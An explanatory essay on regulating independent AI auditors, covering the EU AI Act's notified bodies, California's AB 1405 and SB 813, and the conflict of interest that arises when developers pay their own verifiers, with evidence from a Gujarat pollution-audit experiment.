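The European Union's AI Act relies on "notified bodies", which national authorities designate to assess certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. These bodies must be independent of the companies they assess. They can examine the training and test data, and can run their own tests if the developer's don't satisfy them. They can get access to the model only after other reasonable means of assessment have failed. But the Act lets developers assess many high-risk systems themselves, including those for hiring and credit scoring. It mainly requires outside assessment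 for biometric systems whose developers haven't fully followed the official standards, and for products such as medical devices that may already need one.

California has done more to regulate AI auditors than to require audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, but neither requires a company to get an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

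From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law to register with the state. Auditors can't evaluate their own earlier work or take on an audit if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also can't assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Their reports must describe the audit's limitations, and they must keep the reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

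The final law seems to have a weaker rule on later employment than the original bill. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company they audited for 12 months after the audit. The official summary of the final law, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. An auditor who hopes to be hired soon afterward still has a reason to be lenient.

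SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier of "independent verification organizations", which must show the state that they have expertise in assessing AI risks. They must also report every year on their methods and on any funding that could affect their independence. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version of the bill would have given certified developers a legal presumption that they had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is relevant to a lawsuit over harm but doesn't decide it. The change is sensible because a presumption would have made a certificate more valuable to developers without making it more accurate.

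On 18 September California's Governor Newsom ordered the state to implement both laws sooner. The criteria for verification organisations are now due by 1 May 2027. The registry of auditors is also due in 2027, though Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December as the date. Two months after the order, Newsom announced recommendations in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) that would make independent testing compulsory throughout training, development and deployment. The state would set the baseline standards and could order a model shut down in an emergency. Because these are still recommendations, California officials can't yet use them to require an audit.

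### Who should pay the verifier

SB 813 draws on a broader proposal to license private verifiers. *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a brief on the Minnesota House of Representatives' website, explains how this would work. The government would decide what outcomes it wants, and licensed verifiers would set technical criteria and check companies against them. Verifiers could update their criteria faster than a legislature can amend a law. A verifier would lose its licence if it stopped being independent of the industry. Supporters expect companies to compete for the best certificates, which would reward safer products.

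The main weakness of this plan is that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this gives verifiers a financial reason to relax their standards. A developer who wants a certificate will prefer the verifier most likely to grant one, and a buyer who sees only the certificate may not know which verifiers are strict. Competition could then reward lenient verifiers instead of accurate ones. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, compare this with the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. They add that small assessors may get most of their income from one developer, and that former AI company employees who become assessors may still own shares in those companies.

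An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence that the way auditors are paid affects how truthfully they report (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*). Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report figures just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

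The safety of an AI system is harder to measure than pollution, so repeated measurements would be harder to arrange for AI audits. Random assignment is also difficult when only a few organisations can do the work. But even without a perfect measure of safety, a state could collect fees from developers, pay verifiers from a common fund, and have a second team repeat a sample of audits.

AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. If a model causes harm, its insurer has to pay, so the insurer has a reason to assess the risk accurately. This works best for harms that are frequent enough to price and small enough to cover. If an insurer's liability is capped at $1 billion, it pays the same for a $100 billion disaster as for a $1 billion one, so it has little reason to study the difference.

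Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to set benchmarks for their safety commitments and possibly test models. It could draw on expertise that the government lacks, but if its founders also fund it, it will have the same conflict of interest as a verifier that depends on its clients.

A verifier with no conflict of interest may still use a method that misses most faults. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (NPR, 2026), both evaluators and AI companies said that the science of evaluation is far from able to ensure that AI systems always behave as intended. California is now writing criteria for verification organisations. These could include testing each applicant on models with and without planted faults and publishing the results.
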